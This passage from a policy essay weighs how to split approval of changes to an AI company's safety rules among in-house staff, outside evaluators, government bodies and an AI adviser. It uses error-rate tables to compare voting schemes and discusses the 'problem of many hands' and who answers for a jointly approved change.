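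For now, an AI system seems better suited to raising objections than to giving approvals. It could delay a change for a few days by pointing to a particular dangerous answer, which a person could then assess. If it missed a danger, the five validators would be no worse off than without it, as long as they did not become less careful because it had found nothing. If it raised too many false alarms, they could limit how many days of delay it could impose each month. Mowshowitz's suggestion that Anthropic consult the latest Claude Opus model about changes to its constitution would likewise let the model give its views without the power to approve changes.

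### Three ways to divide the keys

The next table rates the candidates on the five tests. The ratings are rough judgements and could change quickly, especially for AI systems.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Answerability | Resistance to pressure | Power today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | High | Low | High | Low | Low | Advise |
| Trust or foundation committee | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Choose directors; block some releases |
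| Outside evaluator | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Advise and publish |
| Government institute | Medium | High, unless the state is a customer | Low | High | Medium | Test by agreement |
| Court | Low | High | Low | Medium | High | Block, where a law applies |
| Panel of the public | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Advise |
| AI system | Medium | Low | High | Low | Uncertain | Advise |

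Nobody does well on every test, so the choice is about how to combine them. There are three main ways to divide the five keys:

- *Company majority.* The company fills three of the five seats, and any three approvals pass a change.
- *No majority.* The company fills two seats, those of the safety lead and the mission trustee. The evaluator, the government institute and the civil-society body are independent. Any three approvals pass a change.
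- *Outside veto on loosening.* The seats are the same, but a change that loosens the rules also needs approval from outside. Either the evaluator must approve it, or any two of the three outsiders must.

To compare them, suppose the company wants to loosen a safety rule and everyone it has appointed approves. That assumption may be unfair to the trustee. Suppose also that the outsiders vote independently with the usual error rates, approving 10 per cent of harmful changes and 80 per cent of good ones.

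| Allocation | Harmful changes that pass | Good changes that fail | Harmful changes that pass if the company has captured the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company majority | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| No majority | 27% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Evaluator must approve | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Two of three outsiders must approve | 2.8% | 10% | 19% |

If the company holds a majority of the keys, the arrangement gives no protection against a change the company wants, though it could still stop a rogue employee. The strongest existing structures offer roughly this level of protection for everyday edits. Removing the company's majority helps, but the company still needs to persuade only one outsider, and it can choose whoever is easiest to persuade. If the trustee voted independently, the 27 per cent would fall to 5.2 per cent.

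On every measure here, requiring approval from any two of the three outsiders works better than giving the evaluator a veto. If each outsider has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in a given week, the two-of-three rule also stalls in only 2.8 per cent of weeks, compared with 10 per cent for a rule that needs one particular outsider. The veto is more accurate if the evaluator is much better than the others. For example, if the evaluator approves 1 per cent of harmful changes and blocks 5 per cent of good ones, the two-of-three rule approves 1.2 per cent of harmful changes and blocks 5.6 per cent of good ones. Even then, the two-of-three rule is only slightly less accurate, and it avoids relying on one organisation that the company might capture.

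The company would still write every proposal, and it could restrict or withdraw its product without asking anyone. It would give up the ability to loosen the rules on its own, which investors may dislike. Its directors may have more legal freedom to accept this than one might expect. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains that a public benefit corporation can consider more than shareholders' profit, though it also has wide leeway in judging its own benefit to society. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Competitors that kept full control could move faster, so a company might agree to an outside veto on a few dangerous subjects long before it agreed to one on every rule.

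### Who answers for a joint approval

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for the outcome. Shared approval could make this worse. If the relaxed filter helps someone make a pathogen, the company can say four other institutions agreed, the evaluator can say it judged only the tests, and the institute can say it relied on the evaluator.

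Dividing blame among validators also weakens their incentive to check. Suppose 10 per cent of proposals are harmful, and a careful review takes 1 unit of effort and always reveals the harm. If a lone approver would suffer 20 units of blame for passing a harmful change, skipping the review brings an average of 2 units of blame, so the approver does the review. If five validators share the blame equally, that average falls to 0.4 units each, and each is better off signing without reading.

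The remedy is to make each validator who signs bear the full 20 units rather than a share, so that skipping the review again carries an expected loss of 2. But when a validator expects the others to stop more than half of harmful changes anyway, the expected loss falls below 1, and skipping becomes tempting again. Validators should therefore be penalized for a careless signature whether or not the change takes effect. The deliberately flawed changes that test for capture would also help, because each validator who approved one would have to explain its own signature.

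A named company executive should sign each proposal before the validators do and certify that the test results are complete. The company should remain liable for harm its product causes even if the validators approved the change, since otherwise it could use their approval to escape liability. Each validator would be responsible only for its own part, such as whether the evaluator's tests were competent or whether the civil-society body consulted the people it represents. Few validators would serve if they could be sued for every honest mistake, so they should probably be liable only for recklessness, concealment or worse.

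A single company can change an AI system's safety rules without anyone answering for the change. xAI alone controlled Grok's prompt, and it blamed something different after each incident in 2025. It never named the person who approved the July update. If each change required five signatures, the public would at least know whom to ask about it.
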